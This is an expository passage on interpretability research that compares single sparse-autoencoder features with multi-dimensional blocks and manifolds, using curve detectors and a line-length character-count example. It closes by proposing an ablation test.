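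Fel and colleagues give evidence in favour of blocks. They added together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and tested whether each method could recover the separate parts. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each part, while a single feature of a sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. Blocks can also take fewer bits to describe. Stating which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions and an autoencoder uses one feature for each dimension, stating which 24 of 12,288 features are active takes about 247 bits. The difference is smaller if the autoencoder needs only two neighbouring features at a time, as with the count. Fel and colleagues also caution that the best block size in their comparison is not sharply defined.

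The researcher chooses how many dimensions to allow a block, and a block with more than it needs could combine two unrelated concepts, just as a polysemantic unit does. The block for curves had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle requires, so it needs the same check against varied photographs as a unit.

Treating single units as features is also easier to justify in some layers than in others. In InceptionV1, ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units' axes affect what the next layer receives, and the hand-written copy of the curve detectors worked unit by unit. The axes of a residual stream have no comparable role. There, the choice between ten features and one curve depends mostly on which description is simpler, and the curve makes the comparison of count and width much easier to understand.

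However, Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with the help of individual features. They began with direct measurements and interventions but made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at the line breaks. Individual features pointed them to both facts. Tracing a manifold also requires a property that the experimenter can name and vary in steps. Counts and angles are easy to vary this way, but there is no obvious scale for the difference between two kinds of fur. For such concepts, a list of separate features may be the best description available.

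Removing one of the character-count features could test whether the features matter individually. If they do, removing the one for 35 to 55 characters should disturb line breaks mainly in lines of about that length. If neighbouring features can compensate for its loss, removing it should have little effect at any line length, and it would be better to record the group.
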